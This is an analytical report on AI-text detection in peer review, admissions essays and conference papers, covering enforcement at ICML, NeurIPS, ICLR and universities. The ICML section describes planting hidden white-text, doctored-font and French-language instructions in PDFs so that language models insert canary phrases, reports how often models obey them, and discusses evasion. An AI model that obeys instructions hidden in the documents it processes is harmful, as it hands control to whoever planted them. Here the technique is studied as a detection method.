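Later studies have mostly gone back to labelling each review and counting the labels, using much better detectors than those of 2023. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a classifier on human reviews from 2021 and reviews written by a DeepSeek model. They ran it on about 2,000 reviews from each ICLR conference from 2022 to 2025, and on 287 to 460 reviews a year from the journal *Nature Communications*. For the journal, the share classified as AI-written rose from 0% in 2022 to 1.7% in 2024 and 12.3% in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from 406 reviews, so the true rate of flagged reviews could be from 9% to 16%. ICLR reviewers write in the autumn before the conference, so the journal seems to be about a year behind ICLR.

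In November 2025, Pangram ran EditLens on all the reviews for ICLR 2026. EditLens labelled 15,899 of them, or 21%, fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in over half (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). As a control, Pangram ran the same model on the ICLR reviews from 2022. It labelled about one in 1,000 of them lightly edited, one in 5,000 moderately edited and one in 10,000 heavily edited, and none fully AI-generated. This is good evidence that EditLens rarely mistakes purely human reviews for AI-written ones, though some of the old reviews may have been in its training data. The control included no AI-polished reviews, so it doesn't measure how often EditLens labels those fully AI-generated.

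In the largest analysis, *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) ran two free detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on reviews from three conferences and five journal sources. Gusev set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of 110,080 reviews written before 2023. The table shows the share of ICLR reviews that each detector flagged. The Pangram column counts only reviews labeled "fully AI-generated".

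| ICLR conference | Shen and Wang | Pangram | MELD | GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.0% | | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 7.3% | | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| 2026 | | 21% | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| 2027 | | | 62.7% | 16.8% |

Three detectors agreed fairly well up to 2025. After that, MELD's flagging rate more than tripled while GigaCheck's barely changed. Across 415,248 reviews from 2023 onwards, MELD and GigaCheck both flagged 12.2%, only MELD flagged 24.9%, and only GigaCheck flagged 2.1%. They therefore agreed on fewer than a third of the reviews that at least one of them flagged.

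AI polishing explains part of the gap between the detectors. When Gusev had a model polish 2,100 old human reviews, MELD flagged 39.5% of the results and GigaCheck 7.7%. MELD's figure therefore includes many reviews whose content may be entirely human. But polishing can't explain the whole gap for the 2027 reviews, of which MELD flagged 62.7% and GigaCheck 16.8%. In Gusev's least favourable test, GigaCheck caught 65.6% of the reviews that models wrote from the paper alone. If it did as badly on the 2027 reviews, at most about 26% of them were AI-written. Even if AI had polished all the others, MELD would have flagged only about 55% of the total. At least one of the two detectors must behave differently on real reviews than on the test texts.

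Two detectors with the same false positive rate on old reviews can flag very different shares of new ones. Both still show increases in other fields. At the PLOS journals, MELD flagged 1.6% of reviews from 2019 to 2023 and 31.4% of those from 2024 to 2026, while GigaCheck flagged 1.0% and 22.9%.

### The dispute over the 21%

Pangram's figure spread widely, and few people questioned it. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) found "not much reason to mistrust this data". Saha and colleagues questioned it, arguing that people had probably contributed a good deal to many of the reviews labeled "fully AI-generated".

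Careful polishing cannot account for much of the 21%. In Saha and colleagues' dataset, Pangram 3.0, the commercial version of EditLens, labelled 3.1% of polished reviews "AI". At that rate, even if every ICLR reviewer had written a review unaided and then polished it carefully, Pangram would have labelled only about 3% of reviews "AI", leaving 18 percentage points unexplained.

Careless polishing could account for more. Pangram labelled around 20% of reviews "AI" when the prompt let the model add new content, so if 30% of ICLR reviewers had polished this way, they would have contributed about six percentage points. But it is harder to call the label a mistake when the model could add content.

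Most of the doubt therefore concerns reviews that a model expanded from a person's notes. Pangram labelled 92.6% of these "AI", so the 21% could include many of them. The best evidence on how common they are comes from a survey of ICML 2026 reviewers in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Of the 425 respondents whose rules allowed limited AI use, 22.8% said they had used AI to expand notes or bullet points into full text. If the same share of ICLR reviewers had done this for every review, Pangram would have labelled about 21% of the reviews "AI" (0.228 × 0.926). The exact match is a coincidence, since the two conferences had different reviewers and rules, and some of the 22.8% may also have asked a model for criticisms. Still, expanding notes could be common enough to produce Pangram's figure on its own.

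Emi argues against this reading because reviews with more AI text tended to give papers higher scores. If reviewers had used AI only to express their own opinions, Emi would expect AI-written and human reviews to give the same average score. But reviewers who use AI may be more generous for other reasons, such as having less experience. Sharma and colleagues also compared real AI-assisted reviews with reviews that a model wrote alone. The model rated strong and weak papers similarly, while reviewers who used AI were much less lenient towards weak papers. This suggests that many of them chose the score themselves, although a reviewer can choose a score and still have a chatbot supply all the reasons.

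Gusev's main finding is that ICLR reviews of the same paper raised more of the same problems in 2027 than in 2026, which bears on whether the reviewers or AI supplied the criticisms. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, listed the criticisms in each review and grouped those that described the same problem in the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list, so if one review raises six problems, the other raises eight, and they share two, the overlap is 33%. The average overlap rose from 12.0% for ICLR 2026 to 21.3% for ICLR 2027. On average, a third review of a paper added 6.12 new problems to the first two in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027, although reviews did not list fewer problems in 2027.

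Two reviews of the same paper overlapped more when MELD flagged both than when it flagged neither, by 3.0 points at ICLR 2024 and 2025 and by 4.5 points at ICLR 2026 and 2027. Shared wording doesn't seem to be the reason. When Luna rewrote old human reviews from outlines of their points, their overlap rose by only 0.9 points, and polishing raised it by 0.5. MELD also doesn't simply flag reviewers who make common criticisms. When Gusev lowered the threshold so far that MELD flagged 45% of reviews from before ChatGPT, the flagged reviews did not overlap noticeably more than the others.

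If reviewers had used models only to write up their own notes, the gap should have been close to 0.9 points. The larger gap is evidence that models supplied some of the criticisms, but it doesn't establish how many reviewers relied on them. Much of the overall rise is unexplained. Overlap between two unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because some reviewers took ideas from a chatbot and wrote them up themselves. ICLR also changed its form for 2027 to ask for "critical" strengths and weaknesses, which may have led reviewers to focus on the same few problems.

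The 21% is therefore most defensible as an estimate of the share of reviews whose text a model wrote, and it probably overstates the share of reviewers who left the judgement to a model.

### What reviewers admit

Half of the 1,311 reviewers who answered Kim and colleagues' survey had used a language model during the ICML 2026 review process. Of those, 73.8% used it to edit or polish their own writing, 66.5% to understand the paper and 37.5% to look into related work. Only editing or polishing would normally affect a detector's score, so surveys can reveal AI use that detectors miss. Shen and Wang cite a survey of 1,600 academics, reported in *Nature*, in which more than half had used AI tools while reviewing.

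ICML had assigned each reviewer either a ban on AI or a permissive policy. The permissive policy let reviewers use AI to help them understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge papers. Under the ban, 22.5% of respondents admitted using AI anyway. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% had used it, and 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking AI for a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

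Kim and colleagues also ran Pangram on a sample of the reviews. It labelled 52.2% of reviews of papers under the ban "human-written", compared with 37.0% under the permissive policy. It labelled nearly half of the reviews under the ban "Mixed" or "AI", about twice the share of reviewers who admitted breaking the ban.

Only about 7% of reviewers answered the survey, and its figure may be too low because the organisers excluded the 1–2% whom they had already caught breaking the rules, and some respondents may have been reluctant to confess even anonymously. Respondents were also more likely than other reviewers to have won an award for their reviews, but adjusting for this raised the 22.5% only to 23.3%. The other figure may be too high, because the ban exempted ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, and in Saha and colleagues' test Pangram labelled 11 of 100 reviews "Mixed" after Grammarly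 had corrected them. The true share of rule-breakers is probably between the two figures.

Some reviewers had said they would accept either the ban or the permissive policy, and the organisers assigned a group of them to one or the other at random. Pangram labelled 48.2% of the reviews "human-written" under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. Because the assignment was random, the policy probably caused the difference. The effect on other reviewers may be larger or smaller, because this group was not a representative sample.

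### Admissions essays

The clearest evidence on essays comes from a September 2026 study by Isley and colleagues, which covered all 7,462 applications to a public policy master's programme from 2020 to 2025. Applicants had to sign a statement that they had completed the application themselves, and from 2023 the statement explicitly ruled out generative AI. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the applications from 2020 to 2022 serve as a check on false positives.

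| Year | Applicants with an AI essay, GPTZero | Applicants with an AI essay, Pangram | Essays labelled AI, GPTZero | Essays labelled AI, Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 17.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 35.3% | 21.9% | 17.8% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 45.9% | 29.4% | 23.2% |

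The false positive rate is too low for errors on purely human essays to explain the growth. But applicants may have used AI to polish their essays, and both detectors label some polished text "AI". GPTZero classifies human text rewritten by a model as AI-written. The 56.1% therefore means that over half of applicants submitted at least one essay worded mostly by a model. The share of essays is lower, 29.4%, because many applicants used AI for only some of their essays.

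AI use was much more common among international applicants (69.3%) than among domestic ones (38.6%). The detectors showed no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants before ChatGPT, so the difference probably reflects real use.

Two other estimates cited by Isley and colleagues suggest that AI use was similar elsewhere soon after ChatGPT's release. One study estimated that 8–10% of the text in applications to a selective engineering school resembled AI writing in the first year. In a survey published in 2024, 30% of college applicants said they had used generative AI for their personal essays, and 6% of all applicants surveyed had used it for a final draft. The 8–10% and 6% figures are in the same range as the 9.0% of essays that GPTZero flagged in 2023, though the three groups of applicants are different. Students who write coursework for a teacher who knows them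 may behave differently.

Essays became better written after ChatGPT, especially in grammar, style and clarity, but in 2023 and 2024 each additional AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission. Much of that difference came from other weaknesses in the applications. Isley and colleagues trained models on some 400 other facts about each applicant, such as grades, test scores and references, to predict how many AI-written essays the applicant would submit and whether the programme would admit them. They then tested whether applicants who submitted more AI-written essays than predicted were admitted less often than predicted. With this adjustment, the penalty fell to 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for the average AI user, who submitted 2.32 such essays. When they also adjusted for essay quality, the penalty rose to 2.6 points per essay, because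 AI-written essays were better on average and should have improved applicants' chances. Pangram's labels gave similar results.

The programme did not run detectors on the essays, so its staff must have reacted to something in the writing or the rest of the file. In an experiment, five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each for quality and for how likely they were to be AI-written. Their guesses matched GPTZero's labels moderately well (AUC 0.70). They gave markedly lower marks to essays they thought were "very likely AI", and this held after adjusting for quality. But the penalty in real admissions is still an estimate, because AI users may have differed from other applicants in ways their files did not record. Isley and colleagues could not estimate the penalty for 2025, because the programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing their early results.

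## How have conferences enforced their rules on AI use?

Three machine-learning conferences have relied on different kinds of evidence. ICML 2026 hid instructions to language models in the papers it sent to reviewers, and caught 506 reviewers using AI after they had agreed not to. The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track scored its submissions with Pangram, an AI-text detector, and rejected 178 of 969. ICLR used detectors only to decide which papers and reviews to examine, and promised to act only on concrete evidence, such as an invented reference. ICML had by far the strongest evidence, but its method mostly catches careless reviewers and is easy to avoid once people know about it.

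### Hidden phrases at ICML

ICML assigned each reviewer to either Policy A, which banned AI, or the more permissive Policy B. Everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or agreed to accept either policy. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes how the conference's chairs checked these reviewers without using a general detector.

1. The chairs compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
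2. For each submitted paper, they drew two of the phrases at random.
3. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF for language models to include both phrases in the review. According to Saha and colleagues, the text was white, so a person reading the page would not see it.
4. They checked whether reviews by people under Policy A contained the phrases drawn for the paper in question.
5. A person inspected every match, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned the hidden text.

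The check found 795 reviews, about 1% of the conference's total, by 506 reviewers. The chairs deleted these reviews. They also deleted all other reviews by the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews, and removed those 51 from the reviewer pool.

They also desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, without regard to merit. These papers belonged to 398 "reciprocal reviewers", authors who review for the conference so that their own papers will be considered. The other 108 flagged reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration, so the chairs rejected no papers on their account.

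### Why a false match was so unlikely

The dictionary contains 170,000 × 169,999 / 2 = 14,449,915,000 possible pairs of phrases, and each paper's pair was equally likely to be any of them. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, devised the method and show why the random draw protects honest reviewers. (Their co-author Nihar Shah was also ICML's scientific integrity chair.)

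Suppose a reviewer who writes without AI happens to use three phrases from the dictionary. Three phrases form three pairs, so the chance that one of them is the pair drawn for that paper is 3 in 14.4 billion. A review with m dictionary phrases contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so

P(false match) = [m(m − 1)/2] / 14,449,915,000

The reviewer's style affects the risk only through m, the number of the phrases the reviewer uses. Because the phrases were drawn independently of the reviewer, someone whose English resembles a chatbot's is at no greater risk than anyone else who uses as many of them. A detector that judges style can't offer this protection.

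A conference that tests tens of thousands of reviews also needs to know the chance of flagging even one honest reviewer. Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate, or FWER. It cannot be higher than the sum of the chances for the individual reviews:

FWER ≤ (total number of pairs in all the reviews) / 14,449,915,000

Agarwal and colleagues put the rate for the Policy A reviews at 0.0001, or one in 10,000. If they used this formula, the reviews contained about 1.4 million pairs in total. In a hypothetical example, 40,000 reviews with nine dictionary phrases each would contain about that many, since nine phrases form 36 pairs. The rate is much larger than one in 14 billion because there are many reviews, each with many pairs. By comparison, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 40 of those 40,000 reviews, while ICML had a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly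 flagging any. The formula also holds when the individual chances are not independent, which matters because everyone who reviewed the same paper had the same two phrases.

If the dictionary of possible phrases is too small, a conference may be unable to flag any reviews. In one of Rao and colleagues' simpler schemes, the hidden text instructs the model to open the review with one of 1,200 phrases, such as "This paper explores the key aspect". Suppose a conference uses this scheme to test 10,000 reviews and accepts a family-wise error rate of 1%. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 1% equally among the reviews, allowing each a false-match chance of one in a million. But an honest review that opens with any of the 1,200 phrases has a one in 1,200 chance of a false match, which is too high for the conference to flag anyone.

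Rao and colleagues avoid this by allocating the 1% only to reviews that contain a candidate phrase, because no other review can produce a false match. Their method can then flag up to 1% of 1,200, or 12 reviews, which is still far too few for a conference with hundreds of offenders. Another scheme requires the model to cite an invented paper with a random surname and year. There are 109,989 possible citations, which raises the limit to about 1,100 reviews. With ICML's 14 billion pairs, the limit has no practical effect.

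A match is strong evidence that a language model processed the PDF and that its output ended up in the review. It is weaker evidence of who used the model, since a colleague might have drafted the review. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer never saw the phrases. Copying a PDF's text into another document can reveal white text, so the chairs had a person inspect the matches. After the decisions, some flagged reviewers wrote to the chairs and accepted responsibility.

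### What the phrases missed

The method works only if a reviewer gives the PDF to a model, the model follows the hidden instruction, and the phrases remain in the submitted review. Rao and colleagues tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When white text instructed the models to cite an invented paper, the citation appeared in 98.6% of reviews on average. Over 94% of watermarked reviews kept their watermark after another model paraphrased them. In ICML's own trials shortly before the submission deadline, most frontier models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. If models followed it 80% of the time, the 795 matches would imply that reviewers under Policy A took about 1,000 reviews straight from a chatbot.

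Many more reviewers probably broke the ban in ways that hidden text can't reveal. It misses reviewers who write a review and paste only the draft into a chatbot to fix the grammar, because the chatbot never receives the PDF. It also misses those who ask a chatbot to explain the paper and then write every word themselves, because the phrases never reach the review. Policy A forbade both. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model. ICML had over 17,000 reviewers. If half of them worked under the ban and the survey was representative, about 1,900 people broke it, nearly four times as many as the chairs caught.

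Reviewers who learn of the hidden text can delete it or look for odd phrases in the chatbot's answer. Many people were caught even though, as Agarwal and colleagues concede, the hidden text was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. They also acknowledge that the method may catch only the most egregious and careless uses.

Rao and colleagues also tried to hide the instruction better. One method uses a doctored font, so that a person sees an innocuous line about the conference while the model reads the underlying characters, which spell out the instruction. Another puts the instruction in small French text, because some models may read an image of the page, where white text would be invisible. With the French text, which was less reliable, between 34% and 40% of the reviews began with something close to the required opening phrase.

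All these versions depend on a model obeying instructions that it finds in a document. Attackers exploit the same weakness to take control of AI systems, and developers are trying to remove it. If the developers succeed, the method will stop working.

### Objections to hidden instructions

ICML's chairs inserted text to manipulate language models, and the conference's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids authors to do much the same thing. It defines prompt injection as inserting specially crafted text into a paper to manipulate language models, for example to get a favourable review. An author who does this can lose every paper they submitted to the conference, even if some co-authors knew nothing about it.

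The chairs' hidden instruction adds two phrases to a review without changing its verdict, unlike an author's, which distorts the assessment of the paper. But a reviewer who finds hidden text cannot easily tell who put it there, and could report an innocent author or think less of the paper. ICML could have reduced this risk by telling reviewers that the organisers had added some of the hidden text, but that would also have warned the people it wanted to catch. Its policy said that violations could lead to desk rejection but did not mention hidden instructions.

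The chairs put the instruction in every paper, including those reviewed under Policy B, which allowed reviewers to give the paper to a model and have a model polish their reviews. If reviewers did both in the same conversation, the model might have inserted the two phrases into a review that complied with the rules. The chairs took no action against such reviews, so nobody had a paper rejected for this reason, but some authors may have received reviews containing irrelevant phrases. Inserting an invented citation instead would have been worse, because authors might have searched for a paper that does not exist.

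Some people will also dislike that volunteers were secretly tested. The best reply is that the hidden phrases put practically no honest reviewers at risk of a false accusation, while a detector that judges style would have put some at risk because of how they write.

### Rejecting papers for a reviewer's conduct

The strongest objection to ICML's penalty is that it also punished the offender's co-authors. A doctoral student could have a year's work rejected because a senior colleague had pasted a paper into a chatbot. The chairs said they were not judging the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews, and some of the papers already had a full set of reviews.

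The penalty was also uneven. A reciprocal reviewer with one flagged review lost a paper, and some lost more than one, since the 398 reviewers accounted for 497 papers. The 108 other flagged reviewers lost none for the same offence. Not everyone agreed to the ban entirely freely, because authors could require Policy A for their own paper, and any of them who also reviewed for the conference then had to be willing to follow it.

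It is also hard to show that the offence changed any decisions. When Kim and colleagues compared reviewers whom the organisers had randomly assigned to one of two policies, the policy had almost no effect on paper scores, final decisions or reviewers' confidence. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the permissive policy. However, the study compared two policies, and many reviewers under the ban used AI anyway, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI-written reviews.

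The chairs base their case on reviewers' explicit agreement to Policy A. Some of the papers these reviewers received came from authors who had required a review without AI. A reviewer who gave such a paper to a chatbot broke a commitment to those authors, even if the review was good. Agarwal and colleagues write that "the thing we must protect most actively is our trust in each other".

ICML could also have imposed a harsher penalty. Under its code, a reviewer who breaks the policy on language models can have every paper that lists them as an author rejected, but the chairs rejected only those for which the offender was the designated reciprocal reviewer. Conferences have few other ways to punish reviewers, because reviewers are unpaid and anonymous to authors. Banning offenders from future conferences would have spared their current co-authors, but it would not have helped the authors whose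 papers had been given to a chatbot that year.

People who are caught may face further consequences, because ICML keeps a list of those who have broken its ethical standards and may give it to other conferences or journals that ask.

### Position papers at NeurIPS

The 2026 NeurIPS position paper track required the final text to be substantially written by people, with AI used only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes. Authors had to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. The chairs then scored every submission with Pangram, a detector that flags each window of text separately and reports the percentage flagged. With the usual windows, 273 of the 969 submissions scored 100%.

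The chairs were surprised by this and ran the same detector on other collections of papers. The most important was a set of papers accepted at FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, because those papers predate ChatGPT and resemble position papers in style. The table shows the share of papers at or above each score. (It counts 971 submissions for 2026, although the chairs based their final percentages on 969.)

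| Papers | 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 FAccT papers, 2022 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 204 FAccT papers, 2025 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 536 NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| 971 NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| 996 NeurIPS dataset papers, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 996 NeurIPS dataset papers, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |

No FAccT 2022 paper scored 50% or higher, which is good evidence that Pangram does not often mistake human argumentative papers for AI-written ones. If academic style had drifted so close to AI style that Pangram confused the two, more FAccT 2025 papers should have scored highly.

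The control had only 159 papers, though, so the true rate of false scores above 50% could still be as high as 1.9%, or about 18 papers in a track of 969. The papers had also been public for years, so Pangram may have trained on some of them. They were written without any help from AI, whereas the rule for the 2026 track allowed AI copy-editing.

### Smaller windows and ten short texts

The chairs tried shorter windows out of concern that a few AI sentences in a long window could cause Pangram to flag all of it. They chose windows of about 100 words for their decisions, and far fewer submissions then scored 90% or more.

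Shorter windows also let more AI-written papers through. All ten position papers that ChatGPT wrote for the chairs scored at least 70% with 100-word windows, and seven scored at least 90%. With 50-word windows, only three reached 70% and none reached 90%. The 100-word windows were a compromise between accusing people who had used little AI and missing people who had used a lot.

The chairs also tested whether Pangram could tell permitted AI use from forbidden use. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 change it in various ways. Proofreading and light copy-editing were clearly allowed. The borderline uses were heavy copy-editing, reorganising the argument, translation, and repeated exchanges between a person and a model. The clearly forbidden uses were writing from a one-sentence plan, changing the claims, writing an original passage, and having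 a person make minor edits to an AI-written passage.

Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones, apparently including the borderline cases. This is encouraging, but ten passages are too few to rule out a serious error rate. If Pangram wrongly flagged 3% of polished passages, nearly three-quarters of ten-passage tests would still produce no false flags.

The choice of model may also have helped. In Saha and colleagues' test, Pangram was far less likely to label a polished review "AI" if GPT-5 had polished it than if Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen 3 had. In Karr and colleagues' test, Pangram flagged most of the old human abstracts that Gemini had improved. Their prompt asked for more than copy-editing, but some of the borderline uses in the NeurIPS test also went beyond copy-editing. A test with several models would have better reflected what authors do.

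### The decision thresholds

The chairs combined the Pangram score with other information about the authors.

| Pangram score | Additional condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them scoring this high, or an author had another desk-rejected paper | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors said they had not used AI, or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
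| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors proved that they had followed the policy |

The first three rows add up to the 178 papers (18.4%) that NeurIPS rejected with no appeal under normal circumstances. The 123 papers in the last row are 12.7% of submissions. With 100-word windows, 62.3% of submissions, or about 600 papers, scored at least 50%. The chairs were lenient by this measure, since they took no action on roughly half of the papers in which Pangram had flagged most of the text.

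Two of the additional conditions are harder to defend. An author who declared no AI use faced rejection at 50%, while one who admitted some use faced it only at 80%, unless another condition applied. Presumably a high score was taken as a sign that the declaration was false, but that inference is only as reliable as the score. It also held authors who truthfully declared no AI use to the strictest threshold, with no appeal. The condition about other desk rejections could deny authors an appeal because of a co-author's other paper.

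### Why a window's error rate is not a paper's

Saha and colleagues warn against applying their 3% error rate for AI-polished reviews to whole papers, because the rate is for single windows of text. NeurIPS rejected a paper only when Pangram had flagged at least half of its windows.

The number of polished papers that would reach that level depends on how the errors are spread across papers. Suppose authors polish 1,000 papers within the rules, each paper has 50 windows, and Pangram wrongly flags 3% of all the windows. The table shows three ways those errors could be spread.

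| How the errors fall | Papers with any flagged window | Papers scoring 50% or more | Papers scoring 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every window has an independent 3% risk | about 780 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 papers have half their windows flagged | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 30 papers have every window flagged | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If errors in different windows of a paper were independent, hardly any polished paper would score near 50%. Saha and colleagues therefore say that their findings need not contradict the NeurIPS decisions. But, as with student essays, these errors are unlikely to be independent, and reviews that fit into one window cannot be used to measure how closely the errors are linked.

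The chairs' tests do not settle the question either. The FAccT 2022 control scored whole papers, so it would have revealed any that Pangram flagged throughout, but none of those papers contained AI polishing. The ten-text experiment included polishing but used only one passage from each paper. The chairs could have run a simple test that covered both, by having several models copy-edit all 159 FAccT papers in full and counting how many scored above each threshold with 100-word windows.

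### The dispute over the rejections

People argued about the rejections after an author complained on Reddit that their paper had been rejected because of a high Pangram score. Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* lists the main criticisms, including circular reasoning, doubts about the false positive rate and the unfairness of relying on a closed-source tool.

The charge of circular reasoning has some merit. Nobody knows how the 2026 submissions were written, so their high scores cannot confirm that Pangram was right about them. The comparison with FAccT 2022 avoids this problem because the origin of those papers isn't in doubt.

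The complaint about transparency is also partly right. The chairs published Pangram's version number, the window sizes and the thresholds, which is more than most institutions disclose. But authors cannot examine why a proprietary model classified a passage as it did, so they can dispute the score only by proving how they wrote the paper.

Independent evidence supports the chairs on purely human text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts, and it labelled all but one "fully human-written". But it gave the same label to many abstracts that a language model had rewritten, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. This miss rate depended strongly on which version of a language model did the rewriting. If the same is true of papers, authors who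 broke the rule with some models were much more likely to escape detection than authors who used others.

The chairs placed the burden of proof on authors. To appeal, an author had to link to an online version of the paper with its editing history and identify three versions: one from before the use of AI, one from just after the most substantial AI edits, and the submitted paper. The author also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The chairs were willing to consider equivalent evidence.

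Earlier drafts and editing histories are reasonable evidence to ask for, because they show how the text was written, which a detector cannot observe. But the policy that authors agreed to when they submitted required only a declaration and did not require them to keep records. Anyone who had written in a program that doesn't save an editing history could not create one afterwards. The standard form of appeal also suits authors who used AI within the rules better than those who used none, because authors who never used AI have no "before AI" version to show.

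The chairs argued that AI-written text can be fluent and still depart from what the authors meant, that submitting it leaves reviewers to check it, and that it obscures who deserves credit for the ideas. They accepted that careful authors can use AI responsibly, but argued that readers cannot distinguish them from careless authors by reading the paper. They said that so many papers appeared to break the rule that they could not rely on declarations. They considered it wrong to put the burden of drawing finer distinctions on the research community when authors could limit their use of AI or keep records. They also saw little benefit in having AI write a position paper, whose value lies in its argument.

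These are good reasons for the rule and for asking authors to keep records in future, but weaker reasons for denying 178 papers an appeal. Appeals would have taken the chairs some time, but they were the only safeguard against the kind of error the chairs' tests could not rule out.

Authors in the group of 123 had until 15 June 2026 to send their evidence. NeurIPS (2026) repeated the figures of 178 and 123 in its June newsletter but gave no results, and none of the seven items in its October newsletter were about the appeals. The conference does not appear to have published how many of the 123 papers survived.

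### ICLR and concrete evidence

ICLR faced complaints about papers and reviews in its 2026 cycle, around the time Pangram estimated that 21% of the conference's reviews were fully AI-generated. Its rules allowed authors and reviewers to use language models, but they had to disclose that use and were responsible for the output. The rules also prohibited making false claims or misrepresenting results, with or without AI.

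The organisers announced that they would use detectors only to choose which papers and reviews to examine. Area chairs and senior area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, would then look for concrete evidence, such as references that do not exist or false statements about a paper. Because detectors can be wrong, the organisers said they would act on a paper only if an area chair found such evidence. Papers with extensive undisclosed AI use faced desk rejection. Reviewers who had posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own submissions rejected. Authors who received such reviews could report them confidentially, with evidence.

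This approach has an advantage over a score because an author accused of inventing a reference can answer the charge by producing the reference, which a third party can check. It also avoids the problem of AI polishing, because the area chair has no grounds to act on a polished review that is accurate.

But this approach can miss AI-written reviews that contain no false statements, and Duarte and colleagues found fewer factual errors in AI-written reviews of ICLR papers than in human ones. A reviewer who had a good model write the whole review and did not disclose it would probably not be caught. Using detectors for the first selection also makes the scrutiny uneven, since a careless human review is less likely to reach an area chair than an equally careless AI-written one, unless the paper's author complains.

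Checking reviews also takes a lot of work. Pangram labelled 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews fully AI-generated, and checking each one for false claims means reading the paper too. The 2027 conference is much larger, with 60,000 submissions according to a social media post by Hiemstra (2026). If each paper received four reviews and the same share were labelled fully AI-generated, area chairs would have about 50,000 reviews to check.

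## What do universities do with a detector's score?

Most published rules allow a high score to start an investigation but require other evidence before a penalty. In the disputed cases with detailed public records, universities mostly lost because they had ignored the student's evidence or withheld their own. They won when they had an admission, or when they had several kinds of evidence and held a full hearing.

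### From the flag to the appeal

The path from a score to a penalty usually has five steps, though universities use different names for them.

1. A detector gives an essay a high score, or the teacher becomes suspicious for some other reason.
2. The teacher looks at the essay again, compares it with the student's earlier work and often meets the student.
3. The teacher reports the case to an academic integrity office, which decides whether to investigate.
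4. An officer or a panel considers the student's reply, decides whether misconduct took place and chooses a penalty.
5. The student can appeal within the university and, if that fails, complain to an ombudsman or go to court.

The University of Georgia's *Academic Honesty and Generative AI* describes a process in which instructors review Turnitin's results sentence by sentence and compare the essay with the student's past writing. If they still believe the student broke the rules, they must report it, and a facilitator then leads a discussion between the two about how the student did the assignment. UW-Superior advises teachers who meet informally with a student before this discussion to start by admitting that the score may be a false positive, because students otherwise become defensive. At such meetings, some students can show tracked changes from their word processor, and others discover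 that their writing software has AI functions they didn't know about.

The early steps of a misconduct case require little proof. According to the student newspaper Farrago, the University of Melbourne tells staff that a high score does not prove misconduct and that they must consider additional evidence before they report anyone. Adelaide University's *Academic Misconduct Procedure* gives an integrity officer five working days to examine a report and decide whether it warrants an investigation.

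At the fourth step, the usual standard of proof is the balance of probability, which means that misconduct is more likely than not. This standard applies in England and Wales, according to the *Casework note* of the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman there. The code of conduct at Adelphi University in New York requires a "preponderance" of the relevant information, which means the same. This standard is far lower than the criminal standard of beyond reasonable doubt, although a finding of misconduct can end a student's degree.

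In theory, a good detector's flag can meet this standard by itself if AI use is common. But a panel rarely knows how many of its students use AI, or how often the detector misclassifies people who write like the accused student. The student may also have written the essay and had AI polish it.

The OIA therefore expects panels to consider a range of evidence, and it places the burden of proof on the university. The university should tell the student in writing what offence it suspects and why, and share all the evidence, including any detector report. It may hold a viva, an oral examination on the content of the essay, but it should allow for the time since the student wrote it. It should ask how the student worked and invite them to supply notes and drafts. If it relies on a file's metadata or on the student's other essays, it should tell the student which ones and give them a chance to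 comment. Panels should also consider whether their suspicion is biased against the writing style of a disabled student or a non-native speaker.

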